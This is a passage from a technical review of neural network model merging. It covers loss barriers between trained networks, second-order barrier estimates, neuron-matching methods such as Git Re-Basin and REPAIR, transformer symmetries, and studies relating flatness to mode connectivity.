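If the error is raised to the fourth power instead of squared, the loss along the line becomes (t² − 1)⁴, which has zero curvature at both ends. The entire Hessian is zero at each network, so both networks are perfectly flat by the largest eigenvalue, the trace and the Hessian forms of the scale-corrected measures. The formula predicts no rise, but the loss still climbs to 1 at the midpoint.

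Singh and colleagues also use (t² − 1)² as a toy landscape. They build it by multiplying two parabolas, one for each minimum, and then add two more minima at 1.5 and −1.5. The table compares the prediction with the true rise between t = 1 and t = −1 in all three cases.

| Loss along the line | Curvature at both ends | Curvature at the midpoint | Predicted rise | True rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (t² − 1)² | 8 | −4 | 4 | 1 |
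| (t² − 1)⁴ | 0 | −8 | 0 | 1 |
| (t² − 1)²(t² − 2.25)² | 12.5 | −29.25 | 6.25 | 5.06 |

The prediction is four times too high in the first row, misses the barrier completely in the second and is fairly close in the third. Curvature at the ends is not an accurate measure of the barrier, and there can be a barrier even when that curvature is zero.

### Barriers come from the loss between the networks

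An exactly quadratic loss can't have a barrier between two minima, A and B. Its curvature is the same everywhere along the line between them. If that curvature is positive, the slope is zero at A and keeps increasing, so it can't be zero again at B. Both points can be minima only if the curvature along the line is zero, in which case the loss is constant from A to B.

The estimate therefore combines two incompatible parabolas. In the squared-error example, the parabola around A puts the loss of B at 16, and the parabola around B does the same for A, but both losses are actually zero. To rise from A and come back down to B, the loss has to bend downwards somewhere in between, and neither parabola includes that bend.

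An exact formula for the midpoint makes this clearer. Integrating by parts twice along the line gives

L(m) − ½[L(a) + L(b)] = −(β²/8) × C

where C is a weighted average of the curvature along the line. The weight is greatest at the midpoint and falls evenly to zero at the two networks. This has the same factor β²/8 as the estimate but the opposite sign, and it gives no weight to the curvature exactly at the networks, which is all that the estimate uses. In the squared-error example C is −2, so the rise is 1, as it should be. For the estimate to be exactly right when the end curvatures are equal and positive, the loss must bend down more sharply somewhere on the line than it bends up at the ends, as it does in the third row of the table.

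Song and Zheng give a related upper bound. If the curvature never exceeds K in size, the average's loss exceeds the parents' mean loss by at most Kβ²/8. They argue that a shared start helps because it keeps β small. The exact formula shows that K only needs to limit how sharply the loss bends downwards. But this limit must hold along the whole line between the two networks, so measuring low curvature at the networks themselves is not enough.

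When the loss curves upward between the networks, their average has a lower loss than the mean of the parents' losses. Choi and Kim (2026), in *Decentralized Instruction Tuning*, study several networks fine-tuned from one starting point, assuming they lie in a single quadratic bowl. For two networks, the average's loss is lower than the parents' mean loss by exactly β²c/8, where c is the bowl's curvature along the line between them. This quantity counts as damage in the barrier estimate, but here it is a gain because the parents sit on opposite walls of the bowl and the average falls nearer the bottom.

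Ito and colleagues' full formula gives the right answer in this case. At the midpoint, the gradient term contributes −β²c/4 and the curvature term +β²c/8, for a total of −β²c/8. If we assumed zero gradients for networks that are really on the walls of one bowl, we would predict that averaging raises the loss by β²c/8, when it actually lowers the loss by that amount. Training usually stops a little short of a minimum, so the assumption can matter.

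Choi and Kim also tested whether a shared start produces such a bowl. They fine-tuned four copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that handles images and text, on different parts of a dataset. They measured the loss along the six lines between pairs of copies and the four lines connecting the copies to their average. On each line, the loss never rose above a straight-line interpolation between the losses at the two ends.

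To study less compatible networks, Singh and colleagues repeated Frankle and colleagues' splitting experiment with ResNet-20, but tracked the training error between the two copies as training continued. Copies split before any training had a wide ridge between them throughout. For copies split after a few passes through the data, a lower ridge appeared within another 10 to 20 passes and lasted until the end. Later splits left little more than a bump. The downward bend that makes a barrier can therefore form long before the two networks reach their final minima.

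### How close is close enough?

As the O(β³) error suggests, the estimate becomes reliable once two networks are close enough, if the loss has a minimum at only one of them. For networks fine-tuned on different tasks, for example, researchers can estimate how much merging raises the loss on the first task by expanding only around the first network. *Model Merging on Loss Landscape* (2026) derives an error bound in this way. Moayedikia also shows that if the curvature changes by at most ρ per unit of distance, the estimate's error for a move of length d is at most ρd³/6.

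Moayedikia measured how quickly the error grows in logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden neurons, using 40 small test cases with 15 weights each. He started from one task's solution, added a fraction s of the other task's update, and compared the true rise in loss with the curvature term. The median error was 2.9% at s = 0.1, 22% at s = 1 and 38% at s = 2. The loss in logistic regression is convex, meaning it never bends downwards, so these errors arise even where barriers are impossible.

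Closeness improves the prediction less when both networks are minima of the same loss. The one-neuron network from the previous section, with loss (s·a − 1)², shows why. Suppose A has a = 1 and s = 1, and B has a = k and s = 1/k. The true rise is q²/16 and the predicted rise is q²/4, where q = (k − 1)²/k. For the pair in that section (k = 10), the prediction is 16.4 and the true rise is about 4.1. At k = 1.1, the networks are only 0.14 apart and the true rise is about 0.000005, but the prediction is still four times too high. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) rescaled the last two layers of a deeper network and found that the loss at the midpoint grew without limit as the two copies moved apart.

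The estimate may not become more accurate in relative terms as the minima get closer. The slope is zero at both minima, so the curvature along the line between them must average to zero. If the curvature changes by at most ρ per unit of distance, the mean of the curvatures at the two ends is at most ρβ/4, which limits the predicted rise to ρβ³/32. The error in that prediction can be as large as ρβ³/48. Both limits shrink with the cube of the distance β, so two very close minima have a very small barrier, but the error can remain just as large relative to the barrier's height.

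For trained networks, the parabola can also fail long before the midpoint. In *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022) measured the loss along the gradient direction near the end of training for three image networks and found that it rose more slowly than a parabola. Over longer distances, they saw a small, sharp well inside a large, flat one. If the curvature at the bottom of such a well is 1,000, the parabola predicts that the loss will be 500 higher at the midpoint between two networks 2 apart. But if the steep part ends 0.02 from the minimum, it raises the loss by only about 0.2.

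Slopes at the endpoints are no more reliable a guide. In *Toward Data Efficient Model Merging between Different Datasets without Performance Degradation*, Yamada, Yamashita and colleagues (2023) merged a network trained on MNIST digits with one trained on the same digits rotated by 90 degrees, using many different neuron orders. The slope of the loss at each network, measured in the direction of the other, correlated poorly with the merged network's test loss. They concluded that local gradients are a poor estimate of a barrier far from the two solutions. Ito and colleagues tested the full second-order estimate on separately trained networks after matching, and in most cases it was far from the real barrier.

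## How does matching neurons bring separately trained networks together?

In the two-neuron example, reordering removes the whole barrier because B is an exact copy of A with its neurons swapped. Two separately trained networks are not exact copies in any order, so experiments are needed to measure how much of the barrier between them reordering can remove.

### The single-basin conjecture

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that reordering can remove practically all of it. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, give the formal version. For a sufficiently wide network design, there is a set S of weight vectors with two properties:

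- SGD ends at a point in S with high probability.
- Every network in S has a reordered copy with almost no barrier to any network in S.

The reordering in this statement depends only on the network being reordered. It follows that a low-loss path of two straight pieces connects any two networks A and B in S even before either is reordered, which Sharma and colleagues call curious. The path runs through A′, the reordered copy of A. There is almost no barrier between A′ and B, and because A is also in S, there is almost none between A′ and A. A weaker version of the conjecture lets the reordering depend on both networks, and experiments that match two networks at a time can support only this version.

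Proofs cover much simpler cases. According to *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023), Entezari and colleagues proved their result for two-layer networks before any training. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu studied two-layer networks that learn to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. They found that as width increases, the barrier after reordering falls, rises and falls again, a pattern called double descent.

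The conjecture is also very hard to refute. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that there are so many possible orders that failing to find a good one is weak evidence that none exists. They constructed good solutions that no reordering can connect, which shows that the conjecture can't be extended to every low-loss solution. These solutions are not counterexamples to the conjecture itself, because SGD did not produce them.

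### Weight matching

Ainsworth and colleagues introduced weight matching in *Git Re-Basin*. It looks for the reordering π of B's neurons that brings B's weights closest to A's:

minimise ‖a − π(b)‖²

Expanding the square gives ‖a‖² + ‖π(b)‖² − 2a·π(b). Reordering moves the weights around without changing their values, so the first two terms are constant. Minimising the distance is therefore the same as maximising the inner product a·π(b). For a network with L layers of weights and no offsets, this is

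a·π(b) = sum over layers ℓ of ⟨W_ℓ^A, P_ℓ W_ℓ^B P_(ℓ−1)ᵀ⟩

Here P_ℓ is the matrix that reorders the neurons in hidden layer ℓ of B, and ⟨X, Y⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries of X and Y. P_0 and P_L are identity matrices because the network's inputs and outputs keep their order.

Each P_ℓ affects the weights on both sides of its layer, so the best order for one layer depends on the order of its neighbours. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best orders for all layers together is NP-hard when L is greater than 2, which means that no efficient algorithm is known. With every other layer held fixed, though, a single layer is easy. Its score matrix is

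S = W_ℓ^A P_(ℓ−1) (W_ℓ^B)ᵀ + (W_(ℓ+1)^A)ᵀ P_(ℓ+1) W_(ℓ+1)^B

The entry in row i and column j measures how similar neuron i of A is to neuron j of B. It is the dot product of their incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights. Finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly. Taking the highest-scoring pair first can miss this pairing. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.8 in the first row and 0.8 and 0.1 in the second, taking the 0.9 leaves only the 0.1, for a total of 1.0, while the other pairing gives 1.6.

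The full algorithm has three steps:

1. Start with B's neurons in their original order.
2. Go through the hidden layers in random order. For each one, compute S using the current order of its neighbours, then reorder the layer according to the best pairing.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

The algorithm eventually stops because no step can lower the inner product and the number of orders is finite, but it may miss the best overall solution. It usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes. In the two-neuron example, neurons in the same position score −2 and neurons in opposite positions score 2, so the algorithm swaps B's neurons. This raises the inner product from −4 to 4 and lowers the squared distance from 16 to 0.

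Weight matching minimises the distance β in the barrier estimate. It uses neither the loss nor its curvature, so it may choose a short line in a steep direction over a longer line in a flat one.

### Matching activations and optimal transport

Activation matching pairs neurons that respond similarly to the same data. It runs a set of examples through both networks, records every hidden neuron's output on each example, and scores each pair of neurons by the inner product or correlation of their outputs. These scores don't depend on the order of neurons in neighbouring layers, so one assignment problem per layer is enough. Jordan and colleagues use the correlation version, which dates from 2015. In networks with residual connections, where several layers add their outputs to one shared signal, those layers must all order their neurons the same way.

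Optimal transport fusion, which Sidak Pal Singh and Martin Jaggi introduced in 2020, relaxes the one-to-one pairing. It replaces the permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column, with a transport plan that can contain fractions. A neuron in A might then correspond to 70% of one neuron in B and 30% of another, which can help if one network splits a feature across several neurons. However, mixing neurons can change what B computes. In the two-neuron example, equally mixing the neurons with input weights 1 and −1 gives a neuron with input weight zero, which ignores its input.

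Jordan and colleagues report that two separately trained copies of ResNet-18, another image classifier, each had more than 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10. After optimal transport fusion, the lowest accuracy on the line between them was 77%. That is far better than random guessing, but the remaining drop of 16 percentage points is too large for the average to replace either original network.

### Git Re-Basin and attempts to reproduce it

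Ainsworth and colleagues tested weight matching, activation matching and a slower method that uses data to search for the neuron order with the lowest merged loss. On MNIST, all three removed the barrier between separately trained networks. After weight matching, the averaged network had a lower test loss than either original network. The slower method performed slightly better overall than the other two. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67%.

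On CIFAR-10, their weight matching left a barrier between ResNet-20s of normal width, but the barrier shrank as they widened the networks and eventually reached zero. This was the first zero-barrier connection between separately trained ResNets on that dataset. According to *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, reaching zero took 32 times the usual width for ResNet-20 and four times for VGG-16. The number of weights in a layer grows roughly with the square of the width, so the wide ResNet-20 has about a thousand times as many weights as the normal one. Jordan and colleagues note that these ResNets used layer normalisation instead of the standard batch normalisation.

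Weight matching also worked for networks trained on somewhat different datasets. Ainsworth and colleagues trained one ResNet-20 on 20% of the examples from half of CIFAR-100's classes and 80% of the examples from the other half, and a second with the proportions reversed. The merged network had a lower test loss than either original network, but not a higher accuracy. It also did worse than an ensemble of the two.

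Franke, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin*, could not reproduce the zero barrier. They trained 1,600 multilayer perceptrons (networks made only of fully connected layers) on CIFAR-10, with hidden layers of 512 neurons as in *Git Re-Basin*, and merged them in groups of four and eight. Accuracy fell much more than they expected from the original paper. *Git Re-Basin*'s algorithm for merging many networks, which matches each network to the mean of the others, did particularly badly with eight. They argue that this mean may be a poor target because it need not have a low loss. Merging the networks in pairs, and then merging the results in pairs, worked better but still lost accuracy.

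This doesn't refute the zero barriers that Ainsworth and colleagues emphasise, which were for MNIST networks and very wide ResNets. Franke and colleagues tested neither, and they used another group's reimplementation of the code, which may differ from the original. But in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, even ResNet-20s of 32 times the usual width lost 5.1 percentage points of accuracy when merged after weight matching. The zero barrier appears to depend on training details as well as on width and neuron order.

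### Shrinking signals

Jordan and colleagues found one reason why matched networks can still average badly. Let X₁ and X₂ be the inputs to a matched pair of first-layer neurons, before the relu, and let r be the correlation between them across the dataset. The corresponding neuron in the average receives (X₁ + X₂)/2. If X₁ and X₂ have equal variance, then

Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = ½(1 + r) × Var(X₁)

Two identical neurons have r = 1 and lose no variance when averaged. For matched neurons in real networks, r is typically about 0.4, so the variance falls by 30%. Later layers receive these weakened signals and tend to weaken them further. If every layer kept 70% of the variance, only about 3% would remain after ten layers. The formula isn't exact beyond the first layer, but Jordan and colleagues observed this kind of collapse. In a 35-layer perceptron, the variance was close to zero by the last layer,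 so the merged network gave nearly the same output for every image.

Their correction, REPAIR, rescales and shifts the signal at each neuron of the merged network. It measures the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's signal in both parents and, at the midpoint, sets the merged neuron's mean and standard deviation to the averages of the parents' values. For a first-layer pair with r = 0.4, this means multiplying the variation around the mean by 1/√0.7, or about 1.2.

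REPAIR reduced the barrier between matched ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 by 90%, to 1.5 percentage points. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it reduced the barrier from 76 points to 20. The corrected networks do not lie on the straight line between the original networks, because rescaling a neuron's signal amounts to changing its weights. The plain average still performs as badly as before, but applying only a scale and a shift at each neuron turns it into a good network.

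Signals also shrink when the merged networks began from different pretrained models. In *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem*, Sharma, Roy and Dziugaite (2024) took two models pretrained separately on the same data, fine-tuned them for different tasks and merged them. Reordering neurons helped only moderately, while rescaling the merged network's signals separately for each task helped much more.

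### Mismatched scales

Two networks can also differ in the scale of their neurons, which reordering cannot correct. In the example from the discussion of sharpness, each network has only one neuron, so there is nothing to reorder. The copy with weights 1 and 1 and the copy with weights 10 and 0.1 compute the same function, but their average computes a different one.

*Scale-Equivariant Alignment*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, describes a method that alternates between matching neurons and matching their scales. It derives the best common scale from the geometric mean of the neurons' weight norms. In the one-neuron example, the geometric means are √(1 × 10) ≈ 3.16 for the incoming weights and √(1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.316 for the outgoing weights. Rescaling both copies to these values makes them identical, so the averaged network outputs 1. On CIFAR-10 ResNets, the method removed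 74% of the barrier that remained after reordering and matched REPAIR's accuracy without rescaling any signals when the merged network runs.

The paper goes further and attributes variance collapse to mismatched scales. This probably can't be the full explanation, because Jordan and colleagues' formula gives a 30% loss of variance even when the two neurons have the same scale. In that case, the loss occurs because the neurons respond differently to the same inputs.

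### The extra symmetries of transformers

Transformers, the design behind most language models, can change their weights in more ways without changing their function. Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Its attention heads combine information from different parts of the input, and its feed-forward part works like an ordinary hidden layer. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* adapted neuron reordering to this design, which required special treatment of the attention heads and residual connections. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, report that reordering alone often leaves a barrier, and they use a wider set of symmetries:

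- Reordering the feed-forward neurons or the attention heads leaves the function unchanged.
- Within a head, the "query" and "key" weights affect the attention scores only through their product. Multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by the matching inverse has no effect, and the same is true of the "value" and "output" weights.
- Rotating the whole residual stream has no effect if every layer that reads from it or writes to it rotates its weights accordingly. This requires a standard rewriting of the network's normalisation layers.

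Suppose the query and key weights are single numbers. A head with query weight 2 and key weight 3 computes the same attention scores as one with weights 6 and 1, because both products are 6. Averaging the two heads gives weights of 4 and 2, whose product is 8, so the averaged head computes different scores.

Weight matching extends to these symmetries. Theus and colleagues also adjusted the transformations by gradient descent on the merged model's loss, which requires data. Li and Shen applied a version of this to much larger public models and transformed both parents rather than one. They prove that transforming both achieves nothing beyond what transforming one can, so they attribute the lower barriers to an easier search. The first two rows of the table come from Theus and colleagues, and the rest from Li and Shen.

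| Model and data | Barrier, plain average | After weight matching | After learning from the merged loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2, book text | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| ViT-Base, ImageNet | 6.57 | 6.50 | 0.82 |
| ViT-Large, ImageNet | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M, Wikipedia text | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B, Wikipedia text | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

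Weight matching removed most of the barrier for the small transformers but almost none of it for the large ones. Learning from the merged loss worked much better in every case, although it barely changed the order of neurons and heads that weight matching had set. The improvement came from the continuous transformations. When Theus and colleagues allowed only reorderings of the residual stream, learning left barriers of 0.45 for the vision transformer and 1.58 for GPT-2.

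Li and Shen describe the barrier for Pythia-160M as near zero, but a rise of 0.18 in a language model's loss increases its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly it predicts text, by about 20%. Model size alone does not determine the barrier, which stayed low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo-7B, a language model of similar size. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialisation and the course of training also matter.

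### Keeping the two networks apart

*Do We Really Need Permutations?* merges very wide networks without matching their neurons. The average lost 1.3 percentage points of accuracy for VGG-11s at 16 times the usual width and 2.7 points for ResNet-20s at 32 times. It stayed accurate even when one parent's neurons were in random order. These results challenge the usual explanation for why width helps, which is that a wider network has more ways to order its neurons, so one of them is more likely to work.

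The paper's explanation is that the two networks run side by side inside the average. Let z_A and z_B be the outputs of a hidden layer in each parent, and W_A and W_B the weights that follow. If the merged layer's output is ½(z_A + z_B), then the next layer computes

½(W_A + W_B) × ½(z_A + z_B) = ¼(W_A z_A + W_B z_B + W_A z_B + W_B z_A)

The last two terms are interference, in which one network's weights act on the other's signals. If they are close to zero, and if the ReLU acts on the two signals almost independently, each parent's computation is preserved at a smaller scale. The merged network then chooses nearly the same labels as an ensemble of its parents. Each layer halves its outputs again, which makes its predicted probabilities too close to uniform and raises the loss. Temperature calibration, which multiplies the final outputs by a single constant, corrects this.

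The interference is small in these networks because each concentrates its activity in a small share of its neurons, and the two shares overlap little. This depends on strong weight decay, a training penalty that pulls weights towards zero. Reducing the penalty from 0.003 to 0.0001 brought back large barriers for both VGG-11 and ResNet-20, so width alone is not enough.

Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, use reordering to get the same effect in narrower networks. Instead of pairing similar neurons, they look for the order P of B's neurons that minimises the average interference across the data:

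‖W_A P z_B‖² + ‖W_B Pᵀ z_A‖²

Matching the neurons in each layer is a separate problem, which is solved approximately. The table shows the test accuracy of the parent networks and of three averages that differ only in the order of one parent's neurons.

| Networks and data | Parents | No reordering | Weight matching | Least interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron with 512-neuron layers, MNIST | 97.6% | 93.4% | 97.6% | 97.1% |
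| VGG-11, normal width, CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 60.9% | 80.4% | 87.0% |
| ResNet-20, 16 times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 92.0% |
| ResNet-20, 32 times as wide, CIFAR-100 | 74.5% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 73.2% |

The parents' Hessian eigenvalues and trace are the same for all three averages, yet accuracy for the VGG-11s ranges from 60.9% to 87.0%. Distance doesn't explain the differences either. Weight matching aims to minimize the distance between the parents, but its average is 6.6 points less accurate than the average chosen for low interference.

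Keeping the networks apart also lets researchers merge networks that have learned different things and may have few similar neurons to pair. Ito and colleagues trained one wide ResNet-20 on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and another on the other five, using the same five outputs for both. They reordered one network's neurons and added the weights instead of averaging them, which avoids the shrinking at each layer. The merged network reached 83.3% accuracy on the combined test set, compared with 79.5% for an ensemble of the two original networks. Weight matching did worse on this task than averaging without reordering.

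## After matching, does curvature at the minima predict the loss of the average?

Two networks can look far apart or differ greatly in sharpness just because their neurons are ordered or scaled differently. A fair test of whether flat solutions average well must first remove these differences. In one set of experiments that did so, flatter solutions were closer together and had lower barriers between them. But another group's second-order estimate of the barrier between matched networks was far higher than the actual barrier.

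### Comparing networks without their symmetries

Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Networks on Toroids*, normalise each network before comparing it with another. Starting from the first hidden layer, they divide every neuron's incoming weights by their length and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number, which leaves the function unchanged. They also rescale the last layer as a whole, which changes the size of the outputs but not which one is largest, so the network still chooses the same labels. They therefore study the training error, the share of training examples the network gets wrong, instead of the loss.

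After normalisation, each hidden neuron's incoming weight vector has length 1. In the one-neuron example, the network with weights 1 and 1 and the network with weights 10 and 0.1 now both have weights 1 and 1, so the false difference in sharpness and the barrier both disappear.

They then match neurons in a single pass from the first layer to the last, choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity between incoming weights. Unlike weight matching, this method doesn't use the outgoing weights or revisit layers, so it may miss better pairings.

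A straight line between two points on a sphere runs through the inside, where the weights are shorter. Pittorino and colleagues instead follow the shortest path along the surface, called a geodesic. For a neuron whose incoming weights are v₁ in one network and v₂ in the other, with an angle φ between them, the point a fraction x of the way along is

v₁ + t(v₂ − v₁), rescaled to length 1, where t = 1/(1 − cos φ + sin φ/tan(φx))

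At x = ½ this gives t = ½, so the middle of the path is the plain average of the two normalised networks, with each neuron's incoming weights scaled back up to length 1. If v₁ and v₂ are at right angles, their average has length 0.71 and is stretched by 41%. The barriers on these paths are closely related to those from plain averaging, but not identical to them.

To get solutions of different flatness, the group trained networks in three ways:

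- Replicated SGD trains several copies of a network together, with a pull between them that grows during training. Its solutions tend to be flat.
- Ordinary SGD with momentum provides the standard solutions.
- Adversarial initialisation starts SGD from weights already fitted to randomly labelled images. It tends to end in sharp solutions that generalise poorly.

They trained a perceptron with two hidden layers, a small convolutional network and VGG16, all to a training error below 1%. To measure flatness, they multiplied each weight by 1 + σz, where z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and averaged the rise in training error over 100 draws. Because the noise is proportional to the size of each weight, this measure avoids the rescaling problem that Dinh and colleagues identified. The three training methods ranked in the expected order of flatness.

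### Flatter solutions had lower barriers

Pittorino and colleagues measured the highest training error on the path between five pairs of networks for each combination of training methods. The order was much the same for every network and dataset:

1. Two flat solutions had the lowest barrier.
2. A flat and a standard solution, or two standard solutions, came next.
3. Pairs with one sharp solution had higher barriers.
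4. Two sharp solutions had the highest barrier.

Flatter solutions were also closer to each other after normalisation and matching. On many paths between a flat and a sharp network, the error rose more slowly near the flat one.

Barriers remained, though. Even between the flattest VGG16 networks, the training error on CIFAR-10 reached about 20%, when both parents were below 1%. This was much lower than the barrier Entezari and colleagues had found for the same kind of network, but still too high for the average to replace either parent. Matching the neurons accounted for most of the reduction in barrier height. Switching from straight lines to geodesics mainly changed the shape of the error curve and the distances.

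These results fit the second-order estimate, in which the barrier grows with both the curvature and the square of the distance. But they can't separate the effects of curvature and distance, because the flatter pairs were also closer together. Pittorino and colleagues favour the view that the solutions form an octopus-shaped region, with flat solutions clustered in the middle and sharper ones along the arms. If so, flat solutions could have low barriers between them simply because they are close together.

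Their experiments with binary networks, whose weights are all 1 or −1, are more helpful here. As they enlarged networks with one hidden layer trained on artificial data, the solutions became flatter and the barriers between them fell towards zero, even though the solutions differed in a larger share of their weights. Greater flatness or some other effect of size could therefore explain the lower barriers, but greater closeness can't. The result did not carry over fully to real images, since the barriers in binary perceptrons with two hidden layers trained on MNIST remained above zero however large the networks became.

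There are two more reasons for caution. When the group measured loss instead of training error, the results were less uniform across networks, possibly because loss also depends on the scale of the last layer. The three training methods also differ in much more than flatness. Fitting random labels first may give a network different features from those of a network trained only on correct labels, and networks whose features don't correspond are hard to average.

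Sharp solutions can also be connected by paths of low training error. Pittorino and colleagues took the midpoint between two matched VGG16 networks, trained it for another 300 passes through the data, and connected the result to both original networks. The training error stayed below 0.1% along the whole bent path, even between two sharp solutions. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) reports a similar result for two ResNet-18s, made deliberately sharp by training with a constant high learning rate and no weight decay.

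### The estimate against the real barrier

Ito and colleagues tested the second-order estimate in their 2024 analysis of weight matching. They trained networks from different random starts, matched them in pairs, and calculated the estimate at the midpoint from the slopes and curvature at the two parents. This requires only the Hessian's product with the direction from one parent to the other, not the whole Hessian. They then averaged the weights and measured the actual rise in loss. The table gives means over five pairs of each kind.

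| Networks and data | Distance before matching | Distance after matching | Predicted rise in loss | Measured rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 4 times usual width, CIFAR-10 | 800 | 746 | 2.956 | 0.035 |
| ResNet-20, 16 times usual width, CIFAR-10 | 711 | 661 | 7.517 | 0.167 |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST clothing images | 122 | 100 | 0.928 | −0.183 |
| Perceptron, MNIST digits | 81 | 65 | 0.036 | −0.033 |

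The estimate was too high in all four cases, and each difference was statistically significant. For ResNet-20 it was about 45 times the real value, and the predicted rise of 7.5 would leave the average far worse than uniform guessing among ten categories. For the two perceptrons, the estimate predicted that the average would have a higher loss than its parents, but the loss was lower. The MNIST error is small in absolute terms, but the other three are large enough to make a usable average look useless.

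The estimates are high because they multiply a small curvature by the square of a long distance, not because the landscape is steep at the parents. If we ignore the slopes, a predicted rise of 7.5 over a distance of 661 corresponds to a curvature of only about 0.00014 along the line.

Matching also shortened that distance by only 7% to 20%. If the curvature along the line had stayed the same, the predicted barrier would have fallen by just 13% to 36%. Ito and colleagues conclude that bringing the networks closer together isn't the direct reason weight matching works, even though distance is the only thing it minimises.

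Ito and colleagues repeated the test with activation matching and got nearly the same result. For ResNet-20, the estimated rise in loss was 7.431 and the actual rise was 0.189. The failure is therefore not specific to one matching method.

For VGG-11 and ResNet-20, Ito and colleagues averaged the weights and then used training data to recompute the batch normalisation statistics, as Jordan and colleagues recommend. Without this correction, the measured barriers would probably have been higher and the estimate less wrong. But the correction can't explain the whole discrepancy, because they describe no such step for the perceptrons, and the Fashion-MNIST estimate was still too high by 1.1.

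Accuracy can also drop even when the barrier in loss is small. In three further trials, matched and averaged VGG-11s lost about eight percentage points of accuracy, although their loss rose by less than 0.1. The Fashion-MNIST averages were nearly two points less accurate than their parents despite a lower loss. One likely reason is that the averages were less confident, so each mistake added less to the loss. The test therefore shows that the estimate of the loss is wrong, but not that all these averages were as good as their parents.

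### Which parts of the weights does matching align?

If matched networks are still far apart, something other than closeness must keep the average working. Ito and colleagues look for it in the singular value decomposition, which splits a layer's weight matrix W into simple parts:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how much of the layer's input lies along the direction vᵢ, multiplies that amount by the singular value sᵢ, and outputs the result along the direction uᵢ. The vᵢ are at right angles to each other, and so are the uᵢ. The parts with the largest singular values amplify their inputs most.

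Reordering neurons changes the directions but not the singular values, so it cannot perfectly align two layers whose singular values differ. Ito and colleagues therefore trained ten copies of each network from different random starts and compared them. The singular values of the hidden layers were almost the same in every copy. Those of the output layer differed roughly by a constant factor, which affects how confident the network is but not which label it chooses. Almost all of the difference between the copies was in the directions.

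They then rewrote the goal of weight matching in these terms. Minimising the distance between A and B is the same as maximising the following sum over all layers and all pairs of parts i and j:

sᵢᴬ sⱼᴮ × (uᵢᴬ · Puⱼᴮ) × (vᵢᴬ · P′vⱼᴮ)

Here P and P′ reorder the neurons on the output and input sides of the layer. The two dot products measure how well the directions agree, and the singular values determine how much that agreement adds to the sum. If a layer has singular values of 10 and 1 in both networks, aligning the two large directions adds 100, while aligning the two small ones adds 1. Weight matching therefore favors the directions with large singular values and leaves the rest mostly unaligned, which is why the total distance hardly falls.

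The average of two layers can behave like both of them even when their matrices differ. Suppose layer A multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 1, while layer B multiplies them by 10 and −1. The average multiplies the first input by 10 and the second by 0. If nearly all the signals reaching this layer lie along the first input, the average behaves like both A and B.

So the explanation also requires that real signals lie along the directions with large singular values. Ito and colleagues found that they generally do in the hidden layers of their four networks.

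### How strong is the evidence for this explanation?

To measure the alignment, Ito and colleagues add up the products of the two dot products and divide by the number of parts. The score is 1 when all the directions match and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Before matching, it was almost zero. After matching, it was clearly higher for parts with singular values above 30% of the largest than for all parts together, as the theory predicts, but it reached only about 0.2 for VGG-11 and ResNet-20. The score for the large parts was above 0.8 between the merged perceptrons and their parents. Some of that similarity is automatic, because each merged weight is the average of the parents' weights, but matching increased it considerably.

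The explanation also accounts for the benefits of width. In wider networks, a smaller share of the singular values was large, so matching had fewer important directions to align, and the signals lay more closely along those directions. Ito and colleagues also found that raising the learning rate or weight decay reduced the share of large singular values, and that merging worked best when this share was small and the parents had a low loss.

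For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, matching shortened the distance between separately trained copies by 27%, more than for any of the smaller networks, and raised the alignment score for the large parts to about 0.5. By distance or alignment alone, this should have been the most successful merge, but the average reached only 40% accuracy, compared with about 76% for the original networks. Ito and colleagues report that the signals in these networks didn't reliably lie along the directions with large singular values, and suggest that wider networks would help. This explanation fits their theory, but they looked for it after the merge had failed and did not test wider networks.

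The theory also treats one layer at a time, and Ito and colleagues say it is still unclear why this works so well for networks with many layers. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) shows that in a network without activation functions such as ReLU, the squared loss is convex along any line that changes only one layer, so barriers appear only when several layers change together.

The two one-neuron networks, one with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and 1 and the other with 10 and 0.1, show that similarity in a single layer does not determine the loss after averaging. Starting from the first network, averaging only the outgoing weights gives an output of 0.55 and a loss of 0.2. Averaging only the incoming weights gives an output of 5.5 and a loss of about 20. Averaging both gives a loss of about 4.1.

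### Low barriers without alignment

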